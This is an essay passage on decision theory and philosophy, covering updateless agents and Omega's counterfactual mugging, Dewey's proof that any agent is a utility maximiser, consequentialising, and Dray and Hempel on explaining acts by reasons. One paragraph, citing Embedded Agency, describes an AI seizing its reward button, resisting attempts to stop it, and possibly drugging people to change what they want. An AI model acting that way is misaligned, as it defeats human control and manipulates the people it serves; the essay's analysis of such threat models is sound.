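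### How an updating agent can come to pay

An agent that gives Omega $100 may still be an updating agent. The simplest case is one that signed Nesov's $1,000 contract before the toss. After tails, it loses $100 if it pays Omega and $1,000 if it refuses, so it pays. If it had heard about the game in advance, it would have paid up to $4,950 for such a contract, as long as Omega took the contract into account. An updateless agent would pay nothing for the contract, because it would give Omega the $100 anyway. Offering both agents the contract for $1 before the toss would therefore tell them apart.

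An updating agent may also pay to protect a relationship. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a neighbour called Bob buys a $100 lottery ticket on someone's behalf while she is out. Only two tickets are left, and one wins $10,000. Bob picks the losing one and asks for his $100 back. One reader thought she should pay him, but another pointed out that, unlike Omega, Bob will still be her neighbour tomorrow, and she may want him to do similar favours again. The wiki entry reports a similar argument by Yudkowsky that an agent should pay Omega if the offer recurs, because paying improves its chance of winning $10,000 in the next round.

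Even in a one-off game like Nesov's, an updating agent may value the cooperation with its past self that *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes. Suppose it values honouring a bargain it would have accepted before the toss at $150. After tails, paying scores −100 + 150 = 50, so this agent pays even though its probability of heads has fallen to 0, because it cares about something besides dollars.

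An updating agent may also pay if it suspects that it is Omega's simulation. Suppose it assigns probability s to being the simulation and cares about the real agent's money as much as its own. Paying earns the real agent $10,000 if the updating agent is the simulation, and costs $100 if it isn't. The expected value of paying is 10,000s − 100(1 − s), which is positive once s is above about 1 percent, so the suspicion need not be strong.

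The table compares four agents in three versions of the game, all with a fair coin. The "bargain-keeper" is the updating agent that values an honoured bargain at $150, and the "suspicious" agent is an updating agent that thinks there is a 10 percent chance it is the simulation.

| Agent | Price $100, prize $10,000 | Price $100, prize $300 | Price $200, prize $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | Pays (4,950) | Pays (100) | Pays (9,900) |
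| Updating, dollars only | Refuses (−100) | Refuses (−100) | Refuses (−200) |
| Bargain-keeper | Pays (50) | Pays (50) | Refuses (−50) |
| Suspicious | Pays (910) | Refuses (−60) | Pays (1,820) |

Three of the four agents pay in Nesov's original game, so a single payment can't show which algorithm is running. An observer who sees all three games can tell the four agents apart, as long as their utilities and beliefs stay the same across games.

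Other agents would be harder to identify. If the suspicious agent thought there was a 50 percent chance that it was the simulation, its score for paying would be half the prize minus half the price, the same as the updateless agent's. The two would therefore behave the same way whatever the payoffs, but a change in their beliefs might separate them. If both learned that Omega predicts by studying agents' past behaviour and runs no simulations, the suspicious agent would stop paying and the updateless agent would continue.

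A bargain-keeper can be even harder to detect. If it always values an honoured bargain more than the price, it will pay in every game in which the updateless agent pays. On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the general problem that apparent violations of expected utility theory disappear if the outcomes are described in enough detail. For example, $1,000 from a risky gamble can count as a different outcome from a certain $1,000. The mother in Machina's example can likewise count "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as better than "Abigail gets the treat after her mother ignored the toss". She can then keep her word while considering only the outcomes still open to her.

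An observer who is free to adjust the agent's utilities after every choice can therefore make an updating algorithm fit any series of payments. Wakker requires that removing one option from a choice leave everything else relevant unchanged, and a test to distinguish the two algorithms needs a similar restriction on utilities. If the agent is a program, the observer can also read its code and check whether the probability of heads falls to 0 when Omega announces tails.

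## The function that adds one, and other algorithms that are always "right"

McAllister gave up the claim that the word "right" helps predict an agent's behaviour, but one of his readers kept defending it in the discussion under *UDT agents as deontologists*, telling Nesov he was wrong to deny the word explanatory power. The commenter argued that most algorithms can take in data from any source, internal or external, while an algorithm "concerned only with doing right" uses only an internal list of the acts it should take. The commenter concluded that anyone who learns that an algorithm fits this description also learns that it is updateless.

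The commenter illustrated this with the moral philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill. In the commenter's account, Kant thought that reasoning about what it means to be human could settle how people should act in every conceivable situation, whatever their technology or population. Mill judged acts by their effects on happiness, so he would not say in advance which kinds of act would turn out to be good. Someone who hears that an algorithm is "concerned only with doing right" knows that the speaker could be describing Kant's approach but not Mill's. If so, the phrase helps predict how the algorithm will behave.

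Nesov replied that the right thing for "the increment algorithm" is to output its input plus one, such as 4 when it receives 3. The commenter took this for agreement. Another reader then explained that Nesov was disagreeing, because people can just as easily say that an algorithm that isn't updateless does something because it is the right thing to do. The commenter later withdrew from the argument, unsure whether they had misunderstood the topic.

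### A fixed rule can depend on its input

The increment algorithm always does the right thing, but it has to read its input to do so. If it had only an internal list of acts and no information about which number it had received, it would have no basis for choosing among them. A function that always outputs 4, for example, is right only when the input is 3.

The commenter confused two properties. A rule is fixed if it stays the same from one run to the next, and it ignores its input if it gives the same output for every input. "Add one" is fixed, but its output depends on its input.

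Someone could still insist that the increment algorithm is updateless in a trivial sense, because it has no probabilities and so never revises any. The updating agent that refuses to pay Omega is a better counterexample. After an observation o, it picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, a)

Here w stands for a possible world, P(w | o) for its posterior probability after observation o, and u(w, a) for the value of doing a in that world. The posterior changes with the observation, but the formula and the agent's prior stay the same. Anyone who knows the commuter's prior and utilities can therefore write down what she will do under each kind of sky before she sees it. If "right" means "maximises this formula", an updating agent is also concerned only with doing right, and it does right by keeping its $100.

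| Algorithm | Is its rule fixed? | Does its output depend on its input? | Does it revise probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 4 | Yes | No | Has none |
| Add one | Yes | Yes | Has none |
| Commuter, updating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commuter, updateless | Yes | Yes | No |

A bare list of acts is enough only for the function that always outputs 4. The updateless commuter also has to look at the sky to know which part of her policy applies. So the commenter's argument misdescribes updateless algorithms, and it also fails to distinguish them from other algorithms.

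A second reader in the same discussion came close to this mistake by saying that a deontologist must follow a function that "does not depend on states of the world". If this means that the function itself is the same in every state, the updating agent meets the requirement. If it means that the function gives the same answer in every state, the UDT agent doesn't meet it, because it pays Omega after tails but has no reason to give $100 to a stranger who offers nothing.

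Kant and Mill don't differ in the way the commenter supposed either. Mill's standard, that acts are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, is as fixed as any of Kant's. A Millian algorithm would take estimates of how much happiness each act would produce and output the act with the highest estimate. A Kantian algorithm needs facts too. In a common example of Kant's reasoning, someone wants a car loan that she doesn't intend to repay. If everyone broke promises to repay, nobody would lend, so her plan couldn't work as a general practice. To reach that verdict, an algorithm needs as input the facts that she is asking for a loan, that she means to default and that lenders rely on promises.

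The commenter did notice, though, that English speakers who say "he cares only about doing right" usually mean someone like Kant, because philosophers often contrast "the right" with "the good" and associate Mill with the good. A listener who knows this habit can guess which philosopher the speaker means, but the guess depends on how people talk about human moralists. It fails for the increment algorithm, which no speaker would have in mind.

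### A standard made to fit the algorithm

Nesov could have used any other program. The trick that turns almost any program into a utility maximiser also gives any algorithm A a standard of its own:

S_A(o, a) = 1 if a is what A outputs after observing o, and 0 otherwise.

A scores 1 in every situation, so A always does the right thing by S_A. If A tosses coins, we can count the results as part of what it observes. This argument generalizes Wei Dai's objection that we could read any agent as caring only about rightness.

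A buyer who knows only that her thermostat does right by its own standard can't predict when it will heat her flat. Suppose it has three yes-or-no sensors, which detect whether the room is cold, whether anyone is at home and whether a window is open. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations, and a policy chooses "on" or "off" for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. One of them heats the flat only when it is warm and empty and a window is open. That policy is right by the standard made from it, as is each of the other 255 by its own.

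A standard that somebody has stated without looking at the program can narrow this down. The table adds one requirement at a time.

| What the buyer knows | Policies left |
|---|---|
| It does right by its own standard | 256 |
| The heater is off whenever a window is open | 16 |
| It is also off whenever nobody is at home | 4 |
| It is also off whenever the room isn't cold | 2 |
| It is on in the one remaining situation | 1 |

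The first requirement fixes what the thermostat does in the four situations where a window is open, but not in the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 policies remain. The requirements in the last row leave exactly one. If the buyer and the builder both use "right" as short for this full list of requirements, the buyer can learn everything about the thermostat's behaviour from "it does the right thing". This works because the requirements are stated in terms of cold rooms, people and windows, without referring to the program.

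The difference also affects what the buyer can learn by watching. Suppose she sees the heater come on when the room is cold, someone is at home and the windows are shut. That leaves 128 possible policies, and calling the act "right" by S_A doesn't rule out any of them. She can't predict what the heater will do in the other seven situations until she has seen them. If she had known beforehand that the thermostat met some standard about comfort and waste, she might have learned a good deal about the rest from one observation.

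Participants in a LessWrong argument about utility functions drew a similar contrast using ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. If an agent chooses acts by how much it values the states they lead to, an observer can estimate those values from a sample of its behaviour and predict what it will do in new states. Without such values, the only general method is to watch the agent in every state. For example, a robot that can move in four directions on a board of 100 squares has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, each assigning a move to every square. If the robot always takes a shortest route to one particular square, there are only 100 possible destinations, and a few journeys from different corners will usually identify the correct one.

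A machine can violate even a made-to-fit standard if the standard's author builds it from the program's code. The code for "add one" requires an output of 8 for an input of 7, so a machine that outputs 9 because of a faulty chip has done the wrong thing. "This machine does right by S_A" then means that the machine runs A correctly. A buyer may want to know that, but she still has to read A to find out what the machine will do.

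McAllister's act-evaluating function uses worlds, a prior and a utility function that don't refer to the algorithm's eventual output, so it isn't made to fit that output. But the phrase "maximises the function built into it" leaves out those details, so it describes the 256 thermostats just as well.

### Writing the policy out as a list

The reader who explained Nesov's reply also complained that the first commenter had turned UDT into a "GLUT", or giant lookup table, by describing an agent that consults an internal list of decisions. A table would be a different algorithm, and McAllister had only offered a new interpretation of the existing one.

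The updateless commuter's lookup table has two entries, which are to carry the umbrella under dark clouds and to leave it under a clear sky. An algorithm that reads this table behaves exactly like one that scores all four policies by the prior, as long as nothing else changes. Both are right by the commuter's standard, but they have different mechanisms, like the two thermostats that behave alike in any room.

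Now suppose the commuter buys a waterproof coat, so that getting caught in the rain causes her 3 points of annoyance instead of 10. In the scoring algorithm, she changes one number. Never carrying the umbrella now averages 0.90 points of annoyance a morning, against 0.94 for carrying it only under dark clouds, so the algorithm always outputs "leave it". The table still has "carry" in its first line. It doesn't include the annoyance of getting soaked, so someone has to redo the calculation elsewhere and write in the result.

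A table is also hard to extend to new problems. With a fair coin, the updateless agent pays Omega when the prize is larger than the price, and that one comparison covers every case. A table that covers every whole-dollar prize up to $10,000 and every whole-dollar price up to $1,000 needs ten million lines, and if Omega asks for $1,001, it has no line for that price. Each added yes-or-no observation doubles the table's length, so the thermostat's 8 lines become more than a million with 20 sensors and more than a billion with 30.

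The boundary between the two designs is not perfectly sharp. An updateless agent that remembers its best policy, as McAllister's technical note allows, ordinarily reads its acts from a table. It differs from a bare table if it has also kept the worlds, the prior and the utility function, because it can then make a new table when one of them changes. An observer who has seen only the agent's acts can't tell whether it has kept them, even if she learns that all those acts were right. A builder would want to know, because the answer determines how much work she has to do when her goals change.

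### Dewey's universal maximiser

A more technical version of the made-to-fit standard caused its own dispute on LessWrong. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011), a study of agents that learn from experience what to value, contrasts two designs. A reward maximiser tries to get as much reward as possible, so it may manipulate whoever hands out the rewards. An observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser, tries to bring about futures that score highly on a utility function U.

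Tyler (2011) circulated a draft of the paper in an online discussion group that April, and the proof comes from an early version. In that version, Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to show that all O-maximisers share some characteristic behaviour, as he had tried to do for reward maximisers. He concluded that nobody could show this, because every agent can be written as an O-maximiser.

The proof is short. Let A be any agent, and let yₖ be its act at step k. A's behaviour is a rule of the form

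yₖ = A(yx₍<k₎)

where yx₍<k₎ is the record of all its acts (y) and observations (x) before step k. Now define a utility function that gives a whole history the value 1 if every act in it is the one A would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function will do whatever A does at every step. If A is the increment algorithm and receives 3 and then 7, a history with the outputs 4 and 8 has utility 1, and a history with the outputs 4 and 9 has utility 0.

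Dewey's function scores whole histories, whereas S_A scores one act at a time, so the two constructions agree only until the machine makes a mistake. If a fault makes it output 9 instead of 8, its next output can still be right under S_A. But Dewey's function already gives the history a value of 0, and no later act can raise that value, so a perfect maximiser has no reason to go back to adding one.

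One LessWrong contributor cited the proof to argue that people have utility functions, on the grounds that any computable agent has one. A critic replied that this was only trivially true and named the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. In the critic's view, a function that can be calculated only in hindsight doesn't guide the agent's choices or let anyone predict them.

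The defender pointed out that hindsight isn't needed. If A is computable, another computer can run it in advance, find the act and give it a utility of 1. The defender added that someone who has built the maximiser can throw the original agent away. The critic replied that they would only be throwing away a spare copy, since the maximiser contains another copy of A, which chooses the act. The maximiser runs A, labels A's choice with a 1 and carries it out, and the critic called the last two steps irrelevant. The defender objected that without them the program wouldn't be a utility maximiser, so the proof would fail.

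Each was right about their main point. The theorem concerns which agents can take a certain form, and the scoring step gives the program that form. But we can test what the step contributes to the choice by removing it. If a programmer deletes the scoring and sends A's output straight to the motors, the behaviour stays the same, whereas the program can't score anything without A. She also can't change the utility function without changing A, because A defines it. If the utility function were defined independently of A, such as one that counts dollars, she could change the goal and the behaviour would change too.

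The defender claimed two practical benefits for the general framework. It lets people apply the same theorems to very different agents, or compare a human's goals with a machine's. It also separates an agent's utility function from its beliefs, so people can see which part is fixed and which part the environment can alter. These benefits are real when the separation is informative, but Dewey's version of the increment algorithm puts the whole program into the utility function and leaves no beliefs to describe.

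In the same argument, the critic asked what utility function a thermostat actually had. The defender had described a bimetallic strip, which bends in proportion to the temperature, and suggested that its utility function would be fairly simple. The critic could see only the trivial function that assigns 1 to whatever the thermostat does. Another participant explained that motives help predict people because people can do a vast number of things, and knowing what someone wants rules out most of them. Motives are nearly useless for predicting a thermostat, since it can do only a few things and anyone who knows its settings already knows which it will do.

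"Utility maximiser" does have a stricter meaning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the "coherence theorems", which derive utility maximisation from four axioms about an agent's preferences. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity means that its preferences never form a cycle. Continuity means that slight changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

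Transitivity alone rules out some behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses between each pair of three fruits, apples, bananas and cherries, and is never indifferent. It can make the three choices in eight ways. Two of these are circular, such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and no assignment of utilities to the fruits can produce them. So learning that the agent maximises a utility function over fruits rules out two of the eight patterns, whereas learning that it is "right by its own standard" rules out none.

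The exclusion depends on treating an apple as the same outcome in every choice. If "an apple chosen instead of a banana" and "an apple turned down for a cherry" count as different outcomes, utilities can fit all eight patterns. One LessWrong writer gave the extreme example of a utility function that assigns high utility to sneezing at a particular second on 8 October 2011. Dewey's function can make the same distinctions, because its outcomes are whole histories that include the agent's own acts.

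Dewey's construction can satisfy the axioms even though its utility function gives histories only the values 0 and 1. One participant objected that utilities over lotteries must fill a whole interval. They do, because the expected utility of a lottery between a history worth 1 and a history worth 0 is the probability of the first history, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The construction can therefore meet the axioms, but we still learn nothing about A from it.

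When someone specifies U independently, the agent's design can matter a great deal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) imagines programmers who press a button whenever an AI system does something they like. A system that tries to maximise its reward has a reason to seize the button, and the essay reports that it will keep resisting attempts to stop it. An observation-utility agent avoids this problem because it uses U to judge the future in which it holds the button. If U assigns value to something else, the agent gains nothing by pressing it.

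However, it follows from Dewey's proof that the button-seizing agent can also be written as an O-maximiser, with a utility function that gives 1 to seizing the button. So calling an agent an "O-maximiser" doesn't keep the button safe. A builder needs a U that favours what she wants and that she can state without copying an existing agent's behaviour, which may be hard. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent which has to learn U from people might have a reason to give them a drug that changes what they want, because this would make its job easier.

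### The same verdicts for different reasons

Moral philosophers also have a rewriting procedure, called consequentialising. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends on how good their outcomes are, and philosophers consequentialise a theory by building a version of consequentialism that reaches the same verdicts. In the method from *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore 2007), whatever is relevant to whether an act is right in the original theory becomes relevant to how outcomes are ranked. Under the new theory, people should bring about the outcome that ranks highest.

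Suppose someone can stop two strangers from each committing a murder only by committing one herself. A theory with a rule against murder forbids this. A simple consequentialist theory that minimises murders would require it. To consequentialise the rule, we can rank outcomes from the agent's own point of view, scoring her own murder at −10 and anyone else's at −1. Killing scores −10 and refraining scores −2, so the new theory also forbids the murder. However, with these numbers it would permit her to kill to stop eleven murders by others. If the original rule has no exceptions, the ranking must put her own murder below any number of murders by others.

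According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialising a moral theory requires a new consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as the original, or nearly the same, in every possible world. Philosophers have usually wanted such theories so that they can keep consequentialism while avoiding utilitarianism's more counterintuitive implications. *Going Algorithmic* treats a moral theory's verdicts as its output, which makes the theory clearly similar to a decision algorithm. Two theories can produce the same output in different ways, as the umbrella table and the scoring algorithm do.

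Portmore's recipe is more demanding than Dewey's proof because it keeps the considerations that matter in the original theory, such as who is doing the killing. These considerations can settle cases that nobody has yet discussed. Dewey's function keeps A's choices but leaves out whatever led to them. Portmore thinks his recipe works for any plausible theory, while Campbell Brown has argued that some theories can't be consequentialised.

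Critics tend to doubt that the rewriting achieves much even when it works. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* accepts that we can consequentialise a theory, but holds that the more important question is whether we should. *The Good of Consequentialized Deontology* concludes that the project can't achieve any of its goals, including keeping the "compelling idea" behind consequentialism. One possible reason for this view is that the instruction to bring about the best outcome is attractive when we have some idea of what makes outcomes good, but loses much of its appeal if one outcome counts as worse only because a rule forbids the act that leads to it.

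Some philosophers have argued that consequentialist theories can also be rewritten in deontological form. If so, the existence of a translation favours neither side. Likewise, McAllister can describe the agent that pays Omega as a deontologist, and Dewey's proof lets us describe it as a maximiser, but both descriptions were available before anyone knew how the agent worked.

Those who think the "why" still matters separate it from the question of which acts we ought to perform. *The Deontic Primacy of Actions?* holds that why we ought to perform them matters most in deciding which ethical theory is best. Its example is a false promise, which followers of Kant and of G. E. Moore both forbid. The Kantian says that making it would mean acting on a principle that one ought not to adopt, while the Moorean says that it would lead to a worse outcome than some alternative.

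This "why" belongs to the justification question, since it concerns what makes the promise wrong and not what caused a particular liar to make it. So the reply shows that two theories with the same verdicts can still differ in substance, but it doesn't show that calling an act "right" explains how an algorithm produced it.

To predict what a person will do, it can help to know the reasons behind her verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. *The Deontic Primacy of Actions?* notes that many early utilitarians, including William Paley, agreed with utilitarianism about which acts were right but thought that God's commands made them right. As long as Paley believed that God wanted people to promote happiness, his verdicts would match those of a nonreligious utilitarian. If both came to believe that God had commanded something else, only Paley would have a reason to change his mind about what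 to do.

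## A person who did "the thing to do"

Historians also explain what people did by citing their reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, the philosophers William Dray and Carl Hempel disagreed about how such explanations work. Dray thought they show that the act was sensible, given the person's reasons. Hempel thought that showing an act was sensible does not explain why the person did it.

Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), took an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who asked why Louis XIV of France stopped threatening Holland in the summer of 1688. The decision left William of Orange free to invade England, where he replaced Louis's ally James II, and Trevelyan called it the greatest mistake of Louis's life. Louis was annoyed that James had just refused French help, but he had also calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England and keep the Dutch busy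 while he conquered Europe.

According to Dray, this explains the decision because readers can work through the calculation themselves and see that, if things had been as Louis believed, withdrawing "would have been the thing to have done". They do not have to share his beliefs or approve of his aims, and Louis does not have to have put the calculation into words at the time. But his reasons must be good from his point of view, so Dray concluded that the explanation contains an "element of appraisal".

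In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel denied that the appraisal helps to explain anything. He was the leading defender of the covering-law model, on which we explain an event by deriving it from particular facts and at least one general law. For example, we can explain why the oxygen in a cylinder expanded by saying that somebody heated it at constant pressure and that all gases expand under those conditions. Hempel also accepted statistical laws, which make the event only highly probable.

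A discussion note, *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966), gives both philosophers' schemas for explaining why an agent A did an act x:

| | Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A was in a situation of kind C | A was in a situation of kind C |
| Further premises | In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x | A was a rational agent at the time; any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x |
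| Conclusion | A did x | A did x |

The situation C includes A's aims, A's beliefs about the facts and any moral or religious rules that A accepts. The schemas differ in the next line, where Dray's has a norm and Hempel's has two descriptive claims.

Hempel required any answer to "why did this happen?" to include information that gives us good grounds for believing that it did happen. Dray's premises give us grounds for believing that x would have been a rational thing for A to do, but A might still not have done it. Hempel quoted the philosopher John Passmore, who pointed out that a reason can be good without "having in fact the slightest influence on us". To explain the act, we also need to know that A was disposed at the time to do what was rational. Hempel later said that this was his main objection, and that it did not rest on Dray's departure from the covering-law model.

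"Rational" in Hempel's schema describes a person's psychology, much as "good at arithmetic" does. Psychologists design an arithmetic test from ideas about what good arithmetic is, but once they have fixed the test, a score describes the person whether or not anyone admires it. McAllister's agent may satisfy Hempel's requirement, because its builders gave it the disposition to do whatever its function ranks highest.

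### The Ems telegram

Hempel tried out his account on an unusually well-documented act. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, who led the Prussian government, wanted a war with France. He thought a national war would unite the German states under Prussia, and the chief of the General Staff had told him that Prussia would gain nothing by waiting. But a Prussian prince had just withdrawn his claim to the Spanish throne, which ended the quarrel that might have started the war.

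A French envoy then asked King William of Prussia, at the spa town of Ems, to promise that the claim would never be renewed. The king refused and sent Bismarck a telegram about it, leaving him to decide whether to publish it. Bismarck struck out words until the king seemed to have insulted the envoy, and published the result. He wrote in his memoirs that he had expected it to act as a "red rag upon the Gallic bull". The French cabinet ordered mobilisation.

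In Dray's schema, the first premise would list Bismarck's aims and beliefs, and the second would state that the thing to do in this situation was to publish the edited telegram. Both premises would still be true if Bismarck had been exhausted that evening and had put the telegram in a drawer. If we add Hempel's premise that Bismarck was disposed to act rationally at the time, we have a reason to expect him to publish it instead.

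Proving that publishing was the best choice wouldn't help the explanation either. As Hempel points out, someone who doubts the explanation would ask whether Bismarck was inclined to regard publishing as the thing to do. A reader who thinks nobody should provoke a war to unite a country can still accept the whole explanation.

Hempel described several difficulties with his own schema. The explanation assumes that Bismarck thought of editing the telegram, but doesn't explain why the idea occurred to him. It also leaves out some of his options. He must have considered other ways of editing the text, and he may have thought of sending the news only to Prussian embassies. A defender could reply that he must have found these options less promising, because otherwise he would have chosen one of them. Hempel saw that this reply assumes Bismarck was rational in order to infer what he believed. If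 Bismarck had written only to the embassies, the same reasoning would have led us to conclude that he thought that was best. The reply therefore fits his beliefs to his act, much as S_A fits a standard to an algorithm.

The problem is general because we usually test claims about a person's beliefs together with claims about their aims. In one of Hempel's examples, Henry believes that the streets are slushy, but he will put on galoshes only if he also wants to go out and keep his feet dry. If he goes out in ordinary shoes, an observer can still call him rational by deciding that he didn't know about the slush or didn't mind wet feet. With enough such adjustments, she can make any behaviour fit, just as an observer could with payments to Omega.

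Hempel thought that observers don't always have to do this. They can have good evidence that a person had certain beliefs and aims but forgot a relevant fact, overlooked part of what he wanted or made a mistake in his reasoning. If Henry comes home complaining about his wet socks and says he forgot about his galoshes, the observer has good reason to keep her view of his beliefs and aims and conclude that he acted irrationally.

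A further difficulty affects both schemas, because "rational" may not pick out a single act. Hempel imagines someone who may draw one metal ball from either of two urns and keep it. The first urn contains platinum and lead balls, and the second contains gold and silver ones, but she doesn't know the proportions. Platinum, gold, silver and lead are worth 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 to her. Decision theorists have proposed different rules for choices of this kind:

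| Rule | First urn | Second urn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: compare the worst outcomes | 1 (lead) | 10 (silver) | Second |
| Maximax: compare the best outcomes | 1,000 (platinum) | 100 (gold) | First |

The rules disagree even though they use the same values. As with sophisticated and resolute choosers, an observer needs to know which rule the chooser follows.

A stated rule can be tested. Hempel describes an experiment by Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel (1957), in which people chose between small bets on events such as the roll of a specially marked die. The hypothesis that they were maximising expected utility fitted their choices quite well. But the probabilities it used were subjective, and often differed from the real odds even when people could have known the odds. The participants were generally unaware of these subjective probabilities and could not have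 given them as their reasons, so a historian could use this kind of rationality to predict an act without learning anything that the agent had in mind.

### What the appraisal adds to understanding

Dray had already argued that explaining an act by reasons differs from explaining it by a general law. He illustrated an ambiguity in "because" with Trevelyan's remark that King William III, who had weak lungs, naturally lived away from the London smoke when he could. Trevelyan may have meant that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, which is a generalisation about people, or that any sensible person would have done so, which Dray calls a principle of action.

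If many people with weak lungs stayed in the smoke, the generalisation would be false. The principle could still be sound, and Dray thought it would still explain why the others left. So the generalisation and the principle mean different things. But this also supports Hempel's objection, because an observer who knew only the principle couldn't tell whether the next person with weak lungs would leave.

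Dray also thought that explaining an action by a disposition misses what most historians want to know. We could say that Benjamin Disraeli attacked Robert Peel, the leader of his own party, in 1846 out of ambition. This fits the attack into a pattern of behavior, but, in Dray's words, "the point of what was done tends to drop out of sight". If we say instead that Disraeli thought Peel was ruining the landowning class, we can see what he had against Peel.

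The second explanation gives more information because it includes Disraeli's beliefs and aims. It suggests, for example, that he might have held back if Peel had protected the landowners. But Hempel also includes those beliefs and aims in the description of the situation, so the disagreement is over whether it helps to add that, given them, attacking Peel was the thing to do.

The idea of "the thing to do" can help a historian find out what she has missed. In Dray's account, people ask for an explanation when they can't see the point of an act. The historian then looks for an unusual belief or purpose that would make sense of the act, and she needs evidence from letters, speeches or other documents before she can attribute either to the agent. If her account still makes the act look pointless, she has a reason to keep looking. The idea guides her search, but it was the beliefs and purposes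 she finds that influenced the agent.

This method assumes that people usually have sufficient reasons for what they do. Dray calls this a "standing presumption" and accepts that evidence can defeat it in a particular case. In his example, General Monck and other English leaders repeatedly changed sides in the year before the restoration of Charles II in 1660. The historian I. D. Jones could find no logic in these events and thought a psychologist was needed to explain them. Dray's presumption is a descriptive claim about how people behave, so his method relies on something close to the premise that Hempel said Dray's schema lacked.

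### The reason someone acted on

Davidson, one of the researchers in the betting experiment, raised another problem in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Someone can have a reason for an act and perform the act, but not for that reason. According to Sandis's *One Fell Swoop* (2015), Davidson included Dray's book among the works he was arguing against, and he later acknowledged a large debt to Hempel.

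In Trevelyan's account, Louis had two motives for withdrawing. He was annoyed with James, and he had calculated that an English civil war would help him. If only the annoyance had moved him, his calculation would still show that withdrawing was the thing to do by his own standards, but it would not be why he withdrew. Dray's schema gives the same result whichever motive moved him.

Davidson answered that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the act. A historian could look for evidence of which reason caused Louis's withdrawal by asking whether he had planned it before James refused his help, and whether he would have gone ahead if James had accepted. She can answer these questions without deciding whether the withdrawal was sensible.

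But a cause that favours an act may still not be the person's reason for acting. Davidson later gave the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could loosen his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief favour letting go and cause it, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Whether someone acted for a reason therefore depends partly on the mechanism by which the reason led to the act.

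Sandis credits Davidson with an important insight but thinks his attack did serious damage to the philosophy of action. Davidson treated his opponents as a single group, although they disagreed sharply among themselves and drew distinctions that later philosophers have largely ignored. Sandis wants to recover some of their view that reasons don't explain acts by causing them. Anyone who does this still has to explain how Louis's two motives differ.

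### Whether rightness itself can explain an event

Hempel's objection relied on the covering-law model, a strict standard for explanation. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a commentary on Dray's book, reports that few philosophers still accept this model. One reason is that a cause can explain an event without making it likely. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a brain disease, even though many people with syphilis never develop it.

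A weaker standard would require only that the event depended on what we cite to explain it. For example, the patient would not have had paresis without syphilis. Similarly, if publishing the edited telegram had not been the thing to do given Bismarck's aims and beliefs, those aims or beliefs would have been different, and he might well not have published it. By this standard, Dray's premise may help explain the act.

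Some philosophers use the same reasoning to defend a stronger claim, that moral facts themselves explain events. *Expressivist Explanations* (Sinclair, 2012) lists several everyday examples, including the claims that the injustices suffered by the working classes led to the revolution of 1917 and that a boy called Brian thrived because his parents treated him decently.

Gilbert Harman challenged this kind of explanation in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He imagines someone who turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately judges that the act is wrong. Harman compares her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We need to suppose that there was a proton to explain the physicist's judgement. But what the children did and the passer-by's existing moral outlook seem enough to explain her judgement, whether or not the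 act really was wrong.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) with a counterfactual test. We check whether a fact is relevant to explaining an event by asking whether the event would still have happened if the fact had been different. One of his examples is Hitler's moral depravity. To imagine Hitler without it, we have to change something else about him, such as his hatreds or his indifference to suffering. A man without those traits would not have ordered the Holocaust, so Hitler's depravity passes the test.

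The test depends on what philosophers call supervenience, meaning that two things can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Sinclair gives the example of Gilbert, who judges that setting fire to cats is wrong. Suppose it is wrong because it causes needless pain. For it to be permissible, we have to imagine a world in which fire doesn't hurt cats. If Gilbert objects because of the pain, he would not object in that world, so his judgement depends on the act's being wrong. But if he objects only because he thinks scripture forbids it, he would still object in that world, so the wrongness of the act doesn't explain his judgement.

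However, a fact can pass Sturgeon's test without explaining anything. Suppose a man shouts rudely in a library and the needle on a nearby tape recorder jumps. If he had not been rude, he would have whispered, and the needle would not have moved. The rudeness of the shout passes the test, but the needle responds only to loudness. An equally loud shout that was not rude, such as a warning about a fire, would have moved the needle just as far.

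Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's theory of programme explanation can distinguish this example from better ones. Suppose boiling water cracks a sealed flask. A few particular molecules broke the glass, but the water was so hot that others would have broken it if those had missed. The temperature explains the crack because it ensured that some suitable cause was present, even though it was not a further force acting on the glass. Rudeness doesn't explain the needle's movement in this way, because it doesn't ensure a loud noise. The man could have been just as rude by whispering an insult.

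Sinclair argues that moral explanations are programme explanations. The injustice of the workers' conditions could explain a revolution if it ensured that they suffered some hardship that would make them revolt, whether that was low pay, hunger or eviction. He denies that "injustice" must be short for "what the workers believed was unjust". Brian's decent upbringing could have helped him even if neither he nor his parents thought of it as decent. Sinclair also argues that these explanations are open to expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and don't describe moral facts. On his view, then, the success of moral explanations can't show that there are moral facts.

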